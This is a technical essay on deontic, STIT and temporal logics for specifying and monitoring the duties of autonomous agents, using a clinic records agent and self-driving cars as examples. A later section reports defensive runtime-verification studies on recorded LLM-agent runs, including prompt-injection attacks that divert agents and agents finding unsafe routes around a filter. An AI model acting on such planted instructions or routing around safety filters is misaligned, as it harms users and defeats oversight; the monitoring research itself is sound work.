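The letter d has stood for "the agent discloses a record". SDL treats d as a single unit, so its axioms can't refer to the agent. Suppose the compliance officer instead writes that patients' records ought to stay private. For Ms. Vega, this is Ou, where u stands for "Ms. Vega's record stays private". If a nurse is about to email that record to a friend, Ou doesn't settle whether the agent must block the email or need only refrain from sending the record to anyone.

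The engineer could add letters for "the nurse sends the record" and "the agent blocks the email" and write a norm for each act. She would also have to add the facts that connect each act to u. That is manageable for one agent and one nurse, but the list of letters, norms and facts grows quickly as more people and programs handle the same files.

*Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency* (McNamara, 2004) describes a reading between "this ought to happen" and "the agent must do this". Suppose a manager has to get a financial report to the board every month, and a zealous assistant sends it without asking him. The manager has met his obligation, though he did nothing. On McNamara's account, an obligation is personal if its bearer may be held responsible when the thing doesn't happen, and it is also agential if only the bearer's own action can fulfil it. If the agent's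 duty of confidentiality is personal but not agential, the duty is fulfilled when a firewall stops the nurse's email, but the agent may be held responsible if nothing stops it.

### Choices as sets of futures

STIT logic adds an operator for "the agent sees to it that". Its models consist of moments arranged in a tree that branches only towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one way events could go. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the histories passing through that moment into groups, and taking an action leaves open only the histories in one group. The agent sees to it that A, written [cstit: A], if A is true in every history its action leaves open, so that neither chance nor anyone else's choice can prevent A.

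Suppose the agent can lock Ms. Vega's record or leave it open, while at the same moment the nurse either tries to send it or doesn't. This gives four histories, and the record stays private in all except the one where the agent leaves it open and the nurse tries to send it. By locking the record, the agent sees to it that u. If the agent leaves the record open and the nurse doesn't try to send it, u is still true, but the agent hasn't seen to it.

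In this model, agents choose independently, so every combination of their simultaneous choices is possible. Another agent can therefore stop the nurse from succeeding but not from trying.

A second operator, [dstit: A], adds the condition that A is false in at least one history the agent could have ended up in. It represents deliberate action, since nobody deliberately brings about what was going to happen anyway. We can also use it to define refraining. The agent refrains from disclosing the record if it sees to it that it doesn't deliberately disclose it, which is written [cstit: ¬[dstit: ¬u]].

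### Horty's account of what an agent ought to do

The obvious way to add obligations is to give each history a value and say that an agent ought to see to it that A if it sees to it that A in all the best histories. "The agent ought to do it" then means "it ought to be that the agent does it". This handles some cases well. For example, *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, considers the sentence "Albert ought to win the medal", which could mean that he deserves to win or that he had better make sure he does. The two readings have different formulas, and if he can't guarantee a win, only the claim about what he deserves is true.

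John Horty's gambling example shows what is wrong with the proposal that an agent ought to do whatever it ought to be that she does. Bartha (2002), reviewing Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, describes someone with $5 who can bet it on a coin toss, double or nothing. In the best history she bets and ends up with $10, so it ought to be that she bets. This follows whatever the odds are, yet most people would say she has no obligation to bet.

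Horty compares actions instead of histories, separately for each thing the other agents might do. Here are some values for the clinic.

| | The nurse follows the rules | The nurse tries to send the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent locks the record | 10 | 6 |
| The agent leaves it open | 9 | 0 |

Locking the record is better than leaving it open in both columns, so locking dominates, even though its worst result (6) is below the best result of leaving the record open (9). An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A. Here only locking is optimal, and it guarantees u, so the agent must stop the nurse. In the gambling example, a bet pays $10 or nothing and refusing always leaves $5. Neither choice dominates, so the agent has no duty to bet and no duty to refuse.

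Now suppose that locked records slow down treatment, so that when the nurse follows the rules, locking scores 8 and leaving the record open scores 10. Suppose also that the agent itself could send the record to a stranger, which scores 0 whatever the nurse does. Locking and leaving the record open both dominate this act, but neither dominates the other. The agent therefore has no duty to guarantee the record's privacy, since one optimal action is to leave it open. It does have a duty to refrain from disclosing the record, because it refrains under both optimal actions. The record stays private in the best history under either set of values, so Ou is true in both cases and does not distinguish them.

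The method gives the wrong answer if the columns depend on the rows. In Horty's example from the course notes, a student scores 6 for passing without studying, 4 for studying and passing, 2 for failing without studying, and 0 for studying and failing. Slacking is better whether she passes or fails. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 10% to 80%, studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking 2.4. Horty's logic avoids this mistake by using only other agents' simultaneous choices as columns. If the nurse checks whether a record is locked before deciding to send it, the engineer has to model her decision as occurring at a later moment.

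Groups can have obligations that no member has alone. In an example from the course notes, two friends hosting a party should invite two guests, ideally one each. Each host ought to invite somebody, and the pair ought to invite both guests. If both hosts invite the same guest, each has met his own obligation, but the pair has not. Two clinic agents that share the job of notifying two patients could fail in the same way, so the clinic should assign each patient to a specific agent.

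Bartha mainly criticizes the assumption that each history has a single value for everyone. The gambling example violates this assumption, because all the outcomes are equally good if the bookmaker's money counts equally. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with research that might yield either cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. A single value also cannot represent conflicts between one agent's interests and the common good. That seems acceptable for a clinic that sets its own agent's values, but less so for strangers on a road.

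Horty's operator can express more than SDL's, but it isn't deductively weaker. *Agency and obligation*, where Horty set out the analysis, shows that the operator is normal, so it keeps inheritance, aggregation and necessitation. When an agent has finitely many options, at least one is optimal, so its duties never conflict. Norms 1 and 4 therefore still contradict each other after a lawful request, and a duty to notify or erase still follows from a duty to notify.

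An agent can have a duty only if one of its actions guarantees the result. If a nurse already has her own copy of a record, the agent has no duty to see to it that the record stays private, because it cannot guarantee that she won't share her copy. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) notes that this requirement still allows duties that nobody could break, and it formulates stricter requirements, such as that the agent must be able to refrain from fulfilling the duty. An engineer could use these stricter requirements to remove empty duties, such as the duty to either disclose the record or not disclose it.

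### Traffic rules for self-driving cars

Engineers often specify autonomous systems in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that temporal logic is not enough, because saying that a car will change lanes, can change lanes, sees to it that it changes lanes, or ought to change lanes means four different things. For example, a car that hits a slippery patch might change lanes without seeing to it that it does.

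*Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) improves an earlier formalization, in Horty's logic, of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows it. The improved formalization covers four of the six rules. It omits "be careful of areas with limited visibility" and a rule about avoiding accidents where one can, because both were too vague.

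One rule for a self-driving car is not to hit anyone from behind. In the strict version, the car ought to see to it that no such collision happens, while in the refraining version, it ought to see to it that it doesn't deliberately cause one. If a collision has become unavoidable, the strict duty lapses and the car fulfils the refraining duty trivially. More often, the strict version fails simply because almost nothing a car does now can guarantee safety over a long stretch of road. The car can still satisfy the refraining version by choosing an optimal action that leaves a safe future open, and a faster low-level controller can then handle the details. The engineer needs the agency operator to express the difference between the two versions.

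"Right-of-way is given, not taken" was harder to formalize. In a first attempt, each car ought to see to it that it either doesn't proceed or has the right of way from everyone else. But if a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, it ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call unreasonable because the car has no control over the others. This finding also depends on the agency operator, since SDL would yield only that it ought to be the case that the others give way to a sliding car, which is sensible.

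They replace this with the rule that each car ought to see to it that if it hasn't been granted the right of way, it doesn't proceed. This seems to have the same flaw, since "if not granted, don't proceed" is logically equivalent to "granted, or doesn't proceed". A duty to refrain from deliberately taking the right of way would work better, because a car that slides doesn't violate it. They also add a duty for the cars as a group to give somebody the right of way, because otherwise traffic would come to a standstill.

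Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious objection to RSS concerns accidents between other cars, for which a car isn't responsible under RSS. For example, a car that keeps braking may make the driver behind brake too, so that a third car runs into that driver. They read RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such accidents. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to deliberately doing it, so on their reading RSS allows cars to deliberately facilitate accidents.

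The equivalence requires the agency operator, but the practical conclusion probably doesn't. Even with SDL, an engineer who checked whether the formalized rules imply a ban on facilitating accidents would find that they don't. STIT logic also fits the example badly, because in it a car sees to it that an accident happens only if its action guarantees one. Repeated braking only makes an accident more likely, since the other drivers can still keep their distance.

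The 2021 paper gives an algorithm that checks whether a model of a controller has a given obligation. Its authors say this is the first such algorithm for this logic, and they ran it on a highway-driving controller from the literature. The model is a weighted transition system, a diagram of the controller's states and possible steps with numbers attached. By Horty's definition, the obligation holds if every optimal action guarantees the required result. The algorithm also handles conditional obligations.

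An agent has an obligation in this sense when its controller's own values make compliance optimal. This is different from meeting the obligation or being subject to a written rule. If the clinic's agent were rewarded more for quick replies than it was penalized for leaks, the checker could report that it had no obligation of confidentiality, whatever norm 1 required. The check is useful, but it tests the numbers the agent's designers chose, so the engineer still needs the written norms to compare with the result.

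### Duties an agent cannot recognize

Horty's account ranks actions by what they would actually lead to, which an agent may not know. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) illustrates the problem with three betting games that Horty devised. Someone hides a coin that is already heads up or tails up, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet.

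In the simplest game, a correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing and not betting wins €5. Whichever side the coin shows, betting on that side is the only optimal action. The agent therefore knows that it ought to bet, but not which side to bet on, and betting could lose it a guaranteed €5.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call this an objective duty and add a subjective one, which depends on how actions compare across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in all of these situations and better in at least one. The agent subjectively ought to bring about whatever all its undominated actions guarantee in every one of those situations.

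| Prize for a right bet, a wrong bet and no bet | Objective duty | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|
| €10, €0, €5 | To bet | None about betting |
| €10, €0, €10 | None about betting | Not to bet |
| €10, €0, €0 | To win | To bet, but not to win |

The entry "to bet" in the bottom row differs from the paper, which lists not betting among the undominated actions in that game. Betting on heads dominates not betting by the paper's definition, because it pays more if the coin shows heads and the same if it shows tails. This doesn't change the paper's main conclusion about the game, which is that the agent has an objective duty to win but no subjective one, because it can't knowingly win.

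In this logic, an agent always knows its subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them. Objective and subjective duties don't imply each other. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give axioms and prove them sound and complete for models that allow separate values for the two kinds of duty. They don't defend this technical device philosophically.

The clinic can use both the objective and the subjective notion of obligation. If the agent discloses a record in response to a forged request that looks exactly like a real one, it violates an objective obligation, and a monitor that has evidence of the forgery should report the disclosure so that someone can warn the patient. An engineer deciding whether to redesign the agent should ask whether it also violated a subjective obligation.

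### The Miners' Puzzle in numbers

Comparing actions by dominance often gives an agent no guidance. In the Miners' Puzzle, ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. If she blocks the right one, all ten survive, and if she blocks the wrong one, all ten die. If she blocks neither, the water divides and one miner dies.

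| Action | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

None of these actions dominates another, so the rescuer has no subjective duty to leave both shafts open, though almost everyone thinks she should. Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic gives the intuitive answer. It builds the worlds that each action could lead to, as far as the agent knows, and averages their values, counting all the worlds as equally likely. Blocking A scores (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and so does blocking B. Blocking neither scores (9 + 9)/2 = 9, so the rescuer ought to block neither. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) had already combined expected utility with STIT.

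The logic does less well with "if the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A", which also sounds true. Its ought operator has a place for a condition, but the definition requires only that the condition hold after the action. It doesn't recalculate the averages on the assumption that the condition is true. Blocking A still scores 5, against 9 for blocking neither, so the sentence comes out false. The logic gives the expected result only if the rescuer first learns that the miners are in A, because blocking A then scores 10 and blocking neither still scores 9.

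A second example shows the benefit of including knowledge. Alice is choosing between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works but is useless for people with a certain allergy, and the second works for 40% of patients, whether or not they have the allergy. This patient is allergic, but Alice doesn't know that and gives equal weight to both possibilities. The first drug therefore scores 50 and the second scores 40, so she ought to give the first, which won't work. If she knew about the allergy, the scores would be 0 and 40. Her colleague Bethany does know, and in Cignarale's logic Bethany ought to tell her. One could add a norm about reporting allergies to SDL, but couldn't derive it there from what Alice and Bethany know.

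One of the logic's axioms appears to be wrong. It equates "the agent ought to perform this action given not-p" with "the action's precondition holds, and it is not the case that the agent ought to perform it given p". In a world where the precondition for blocking shaft A holds, the rescuer has no obligation to block it under any condition, yet the axiom implies that there is one. Cignarale's soundness proof omits the case where the action isn't one of the best available. Requiring on both sides of the equivalence that the action have the highest expected value would fix the axiom. The result for the Miners' Puzzle doesn't depend on this axiom.

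The assumption that all worlds are equally likely is a bigger obstacle for a clinic, and Cignarale leaves other probabilities to future work. Suppose that disclosing a record immediately scores 10 if the request is genuine and 0 if it is forged, and that ringing the authority first scores 9 either way. If both cases are equally likely, the agent ought to ring. If 99 requests in 100 are genuine, immediate disclosure scores 9.9 on average, and the agent ought to disclose immediately. If the compliance officer then changes the score for giving a record to a forger to −100, the average falls to 8.9, and the agent ought to ring. A norm that the agent must verify every request would be easier to write, and SDL can express it.

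### Logics of belief, desire and intention

Selmer Bringsjord, who led the work on the hospital-robot codes, thinks machine ethics needs a much richer language than STIT logic. In *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) present the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" and operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, says, desires, intends and is obliged to do at a given time. They start from the premise that machines that are powerful, autonomous and intelligent are dangerous.

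Their main example is akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. An akratic robot believes that it ought to do one thing but desires to do another, which it knows would prevent it from doing its duty. Its desire overrides its belief and it does the forbidden thing. Later it believes that it should have done its duty. They argue that a single lapse of this kind by a military robot could affect millions of people, and they describe a demonstration with two real robots. They acknowledge that "overriding" is purely mechanical here and leaves out the surge of emotion that people feel.

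Defining akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, requires operators for belief and desire. Standard deontic logic (SDL) has neither, so it can't distinguish an akratic robot from one that broke a rule out of ignorance. Someone repairing the robot would want to know which it was. But SDL is enough for a monitor that only has to detect the breach, because the monitor doesn't need the robot's reasons.

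The richer language makes proofs much harder. The calculus is a first-order modal logic, and even without the modal operators, theorem proving in first-order logic can simulate any computation, so no program can decide for every formula whether it is a theorem. If a prover has been searching for an hour, the proof may be a minute away or may not exist. An agent that takes only actions it can prove permissible would need a time limit, and someone would have to decide what it does when time runs out.

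Bringsjord and Giancola describe an architecture that tries faster methods before the calculus, which is "more powerful, but slower". A fast, shallow layer processes each situation first. If the case seems to need ethical reasoning, another layer searches for a similar past case, and the system uses the calculus only if that search fails. A further layer adds counterfactual conditionals, such as what would have happened if the robot had been more empathetic. This arrangement seems sensible, and it implies that most decisions don't need the richest logic.

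Someone also has to write down what the agent believes and desires at each moment. That may be feasible for a robot with a hand-written program, but an agent that learned its behaviour from examples has no such list. Bringsjord and Giancola point out that one can in principle describe any component in logic, including a neural network. But describing a network's arithmetic this way wouldn't show which parts of it, if any, amount to a desire.

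In many norms that mention knowledge, a single propositional letter can replace the knowledge operator. If the agent must not disclose a record to anyone it knows to be suspended, the engineer can use a letter that means "the staff list shows this person as suspended", which a program can look up. This no longer works when a duty depends on what one party knows about another's knowledge. For example, Bethany has a duty to tell Alice about the allergy, but she would have no reason to speak if she knew that Alice had already seen the chart. If the clinic wants its agent to derive such duties, the engineer should add a knowledge operator, but she can still leave out desires and intentions.

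## Obligations over time, and checking what an agent did

Norm 2 requires the clinic's agent to notify a patient whose record it has disclosed, but it doesn't specify when. An agent that had notified nobody after three months could claim that it would still notify the patient. Suppose the compliance officer closes this gap by adding "within 24 hours".

SDL cannot state the new norm directly. The letter n, "the agent notifies the patient", is true whether the notice goes out after five hours or five weeks. The engineer could redefine n as "the agent notifies the patient within 24 hours of the disclosure", but then another program has to work out from the clock whether n is true. She would also have to add by hand the fact that a notice within 24 hours is also a notice within 48. Alternatively, she could use separate letters for each hour, but a month would then require 720 letters for disclosure,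 720 for notice, and a norm for every hour in which a leak might happen. SDL can handle such a list in principle, but the list would be tedious to write and read.

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) distinguishes achievement duties from maintenance duties. An achievement duty requires something to happen at least once while the duty is in force, as with the notice. A maintenance duty requires something to hold throughout that period, as with confidentiality. Maintenance duties can also have time limits. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives the example that a person who tests positive for Covid-19 may not leave the house for 15 days. It also points out that when acts have time limits, a monitor has to react if an act doesn't happen in time. A monitor that runs only when the agent does something would never report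 a missing notice, so the monitor needs a clock as well as a log of the agent's actions.

Setting a deadline also leaves open whether the duty continues after it passes. The duty to notify should persist, because a patient would still rather hear about a leak late than never, but a duty to send a reminder before an appointment should lapse once the appointment is over. The norm format in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) has a field for the deadline, and the clinic would need another for whether the duty continues after the deadline.

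### Always, eventually and once

Temporal logic evaluates formulas on a run, which is a sequence of states, such as the entries in an agent's log. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, has these operators among others:

- GA ("always"): A holds now and at every later step.
- FA ("eventually"): A holds now or at some later step.
- XA ("next"): A holds at the next step.
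- A U B ("until"): B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that.

Some versions add operators for the past, such as "once A", which means A holds now or held at some earlier step. Metric versions add time limits, so F≤24 A means A holds at some point in the next 24 hours.

None of these operators expresses obligation. G¬d means that the agent never discloses a record, so it is false of any run that contains a leak, whereas O¬d in SDL can stay true after one. The notification duty becomes G(d → F n) without a deadline and G(d → F≤24 n) with one. A monitor watching a running agent can never report a breach of the first version, because the agent might still send a notice later. It can report a breach of the second as soon as 24 hours have passed since a disclosure with no notice.

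Here are two short logs to check by hand.

| Hour | Log 1 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent discloses Ms. Vega's record | The agent discloses Ms. Vega's record |
| 9 | It sends a reminder | It notifies Mr. Osei of a leak from the day before |
| 20 | It notifies Ms. Vega | It sends a reminder |
| 30 | | It notifies Ms. Vega |

In log 1, d is true only at hour 0, so the formula requires n to be true at some point up to hour 24, and n is true at hour 20. At every other hour d is false and the conditional holds trivially, so the log complies with the notification duty.

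Log 2 also satisfies G(d → F≤24 n), because n is true at hour 9, although that notice went to the wrong patient. The engineer needs a first-order version, which can refer to individuals: for every patient p, G(disclose(p) → F≤24 notify(p)). This formula fails for Ms. Vega, whose notice arrives at hour 30. To distinguish a late notice from a missing one, the engineer can keep the formula without a deadline as a second test, which log 2 passes.

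### The case for stopping there

An engineer could reasonably ask why a monitor needs the operator O. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018) describe checking compliance as establishing whether the observed events respect a given property. To do that, a monitor needs only the pattern that counts as a violation.

The duties that cause trouble in SDL are easy to handle this way. The ban on disclosure is G¬d, the duty to notify is G(d → F≤24 n), and the norm against needless notices is G(n → once d). Log 1 violates the ban and satisfies the other two. G¬d logically implies the notification formula. The same kind of redundancy was a defect in SDL, but it does no harm here because the monitor tests each formula separately and doesn't derive duties from them, such as a duty to send a false alarm.

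Deontic terms can also serve as mere labels. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith label actions in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then query the model in temporal logic. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) uses LTL directly to represent moral and social norms for agents whose actions have uncertain results.

Temporal specifications have become the usual choice for agents built on large language models. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for such agents. They write that temporal logic "dominates the specification literature" and define a safety property of a plan as a temporal logic formula. The main search took ten days and one reviewer did the original screening, so the review is a better guide to what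 researchers use than to how well it works.

Results from tests of language models and agents suggest that the choice of logic is not the main difficulty. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a filter stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they finished under 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. A pattern that describes a violation is enough to block an action, but it doesn't specify what the agent ought to do instead.

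Written law has also been formalized less than technical rules. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the European Union's data protection law, cites work in which researchers extracted temporal policies with over 1,000 binary operators from engineers' descriptions of a protocol. It reports no known study on that scale for legal provisions, though other researchers had formalized smaller parts of privacy law and monitored some of them in industrial logs.

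### Five rules replayed on recorded agents

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what temporal formulas can catch. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The rule about destruction is G(destroy(x) → once approved(x)), where x is the thing the action affects. They call these rules obligations, though none contains an obligation operator.

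They took agent runs that other researchers had recorded and passed the tool calls to checking programs, chiefly an existing monitor called MonPoly. They ran no agents themselves. AgentDojo is a benchmark that includes both ordinary runs and runs with planted instructions meant to divert the agent from its task. STAC contains sequences of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

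| Recorded runs | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The false-alarm rate for AgentDojo is uncertain because there were only 123 ordinary runs, giving a 95% interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the pattern was similar across the 22 sets of undefended runs in AgentDojo's collection, with detection rates from 48.4% to 91.7% and false-alarm rates from 16.7% to 34.8%. Three other checkers flagged the same number of STAC runs as MonPoly, so a programming error is unlikely to explain that figure. R-Judge's rate is low because most of its unsafe cases involve what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, and these rules cover only actions.

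The rules were too coarse for ordinary work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of legitimate runs, because legitimate banking tasks also involve paying bills. The approval condition should have separated the two, but none of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the user states a task at the start and sends no further messages. Each rule therefore flagged every risky action, and a list of keywords would have given the same result.

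A more specific rule did better by flagging a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. It cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44.0% under the general rule about money to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A narrower rule is bound to raise fewer alarms, so the small loss in detection is more informative than the drop in false alarms.

Kekatos and colleagues also looked at τ-bench, a benchmark whose policy requires agents to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they couldn't use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

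None of the three attack collections recorded clock times either, so the team wrote its own logs to test time limits. One rule allowed an agent to export data only if it had received consent within the previous 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and flagged one at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted an export at hour 60. The test shows that the language can express such limits, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break them. The clinic's agent should at least log the time of each act, the patient concerned, and the approval that each risky act relies on.

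A companion paper, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), warns that a single tool call can make several facts true at once. If the log records these facts as successive steps and the monitor counts steps as time, every time limit silently stretches. The paper also argues that some duties about place need more than first-order temporal logic. Suppose a record must never be able to reach an outside server through any chain of open connections. A first-order formula can describe a chain of a fixed length, such as two or ten connections, but in general it can't describe a chain of any length. The connections may also change while the agent runs.

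### A privacy law that the formulas misjudge

Governatori objects that norms are not just patterns of events. The example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

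Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The company has a defence for collecting the personal information, but it was never permitted to do so. It therefore wasn't permitted to collect the medical information, which the act treats as separate. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

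To write the act in LTL, Governatori represents a ban on A as G¬A. With permission defined as in SDL, PA becomes ¬G¬A. But that is equivalent to FA, so "the company may collect" becomes "the company will at some point collect". The defence in section 2 is also awkward. "If collection is forbidden and happens" becomes G¬collect ∧ collect, which can never be true. Governatori therefore borrows the ⊗ of compensation chains and gives it a temporal meaning. ¬collect ⊗ destroy is true if the company never collects, or if it collects and destroys at that moment or later. The act then becomes four formulas:

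1. ¬order → (¬collect ⊗ destroy)
2. order → F collect
3. G¬collect → G¬medical
4. F collect → F medical

The company's run is illegal, yet it satisfies all four formulas. The destruction satisfies formula 1. Formula 2 holds trivially because there is no court order. Formula 3 applies only to companies that do not collect personal information, and formula 4 holds because the company collected both personal and medical information. A company that collected and destroyed personal information without collecting medical information would have behaved better, but it would fail formula 4, which requires anyone who collects personal information to collect medical information too.

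Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in these formulas and not in LTL. Being permitted to do something is quite different from eventually doing it, so nobody should expect F to express permission. They sort runs into three classes instead, with formulas that simplify to these:

| Verdict on the run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬collect ∧ ¬medical)) |
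| Weakly compliant (every illegal collection is followed by destruction) | F(¬order ∧ collect) ∧ G((¬order ∧ collect) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (collect ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Every run falls into exactly one class. The disputed run is a violation because the company collected medical information without an order. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would probably set a time limit for destroying the information, and that "before accessing it" is better written as "not read until destroyed".

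The reply shows that LTL can state which runs break this act. But section 3 of the act refers to a permission, whereas the formulas refer only to a court order. Someone had to work out that the permission to collect medical information depends on the permission in section 1, which depends on the order. Suppose parliament later lets companies collect personal information with the person's consent. In a logic that represents permissions, an engineer adds one rule, and the permission to collect medical information follows. In the table, she has to replace "order" with "order or consent" in five places.

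Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply, conceding that the example shows only that one formalization fails, and that one could first decide which runs are legal and then write formulas to fit. Governatori calls such formulas useless because people have already done the reasoning. That seems too strong, since a monitor can check millions of runs after people do the reasoning once, but the objection is fair if the law changes often. Neufeld also warns that people can make mistakes when translating norms into LTL by hand. In the abstract of a later talk, Governatori still argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or conflicts with the expected legal outcomes.

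SDL does not solve the problem, because the same paradox arises there, as Governatori admits. The clinic could instead use a defeasible logic to work out its duties and permissions, then give the monitor temporal formulas that describe what would count as a violation. The engineer would have to regenerate the formulas whenever a norm changed.

### Obligation and time in one logic

Other systems combine deontic and temporal operators in one language. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) extends SDL with the temporal operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Each time has its own relation of acceptability between worlds, so OA is true at a given time if A is true at that time in every world acceptable then.

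The order of the operators O and G matters. OG¬d means that today's rules require the agent never to disclose a record. GO¬d means that a ban on disclosure will be in force at every future time. If the clinic plans to repeal the ban next year, the first can be true and the second false. LTL can only write both as G¬d, so it can't distinguish what today's rules require in the future from what future rules will require.

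The notification duty becomes G(d → OF n). To express the deadline, the engineer can make each step an hour long and build "within 24 hours" from nested "next" operators. But the logic still has SDL's problems with violations. If O¬d and OF n both hold after a leak, aggregation combines them into a duty to send a false alarm. Duties also don't persist automatically, because acceptability can change freely from one hour to the next. A duty to notify at hour 3 doesn't imply one at hour 4, even if the agent has sent nothing.

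Priya and Rao applied their logic to COMPAS, a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote ethical properties as formulas and tested them with a theorem prover. Both systems failed some fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied others. But checking whether a system has a property doesn't by itself require the obligation operator O, and much of the ethical judgment lay in choosing the properties. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) also writes its duties in deontic temporal logic, then compiles them into logical constraints for verification. The deontic notation can still help the people who write and review the rules.

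*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines time, obligation and agency. The clinic would need all three only if a duty depended on both when something happened and who could have prevented it.

### Actions that create duties

In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) address how duties begin, persist and end. The situation calculus is a language for reasoning about actions, in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. For each fact that can change, an axiom specifies which actions make it true and which make it false; all other actions leave it as it was. Kalala and colleagues treat acceptability as another such fact, so actions can change an agent's duties.

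In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it. Locking it ends that duty and creates a duty to notify the manager, which lasts until the agent does so. Their main theorem has three parts:

- Creation: after an action that produces a duty, the duty holds.
- Stoppage: if an action leaves the required fact true, the duty ends.
- Persistence: if an action leaves the required fact false, the duty continues.

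This suits the duty to notify a patient after a leak. Disclosing a record would create the duty, which would remain through any number of reminders and log entries until the notice went out. The theorem sets no time limit, but each action in this language has a time, so an engineer could compare the time of the disclosure with the current time and report an overdue notice.

The theorem doesn't suit duties that an agent must fulfil at all times. Suppose the agent has a duty to keep Ms. Vega's record private and sends a reminder to someone else. The duty then ends under the rule of stoppage, because the record is still private. Under the rule of persistence, the duty would continue only if the record were not private. The clinic would have to state its ban on disclosure separately.

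The proof of stoppage also seems to contain a mistake. A duty has ended if the required fact is false in at least one acceptable situation. The proof instead concludes that the fact is false in every acceptable situation, which by the paper's definition makes its opposite obligatory. Once the agent had notified the manager, it would then be obligatory that the manager had not been notified. The paper omits the proofs of creation and persistence.

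For a single clinic, a list of open duties may be enough. When the agent discloses a record, a program adds an entry with the patient's name and a 24-hour deadline. The program removes the entry when the agent notifies that patient. If the deadline passes first, it reports a breach and keeps the entry open. The ban on disclosure is not on this list, because the monitor has to check it at every step.

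## Testing logics against each other

The clinic's engineer now has a long list of candidate logics, and each one either derives duties she doesn't want or misses some that she does. To compare them by machine, she can list formulas that a suitable logic should prove and formulas that it shouldn't, then run two kinds of program on each formula in each logic. A theorem prover searches for a proof, and a countermodel finder searches for a model in which the formula is false. Finding such a model shows that no proof exists.

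### The meta-ethical robot

In 2011 the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst sketched a "meta-ethical robot" that runs this comparison on its own reasoning. He reasoned that a robot's list of dos and don'ts may be inconsistent or incomplete under one logic but acceptable under another, so the robot should be able to examine its logic too.

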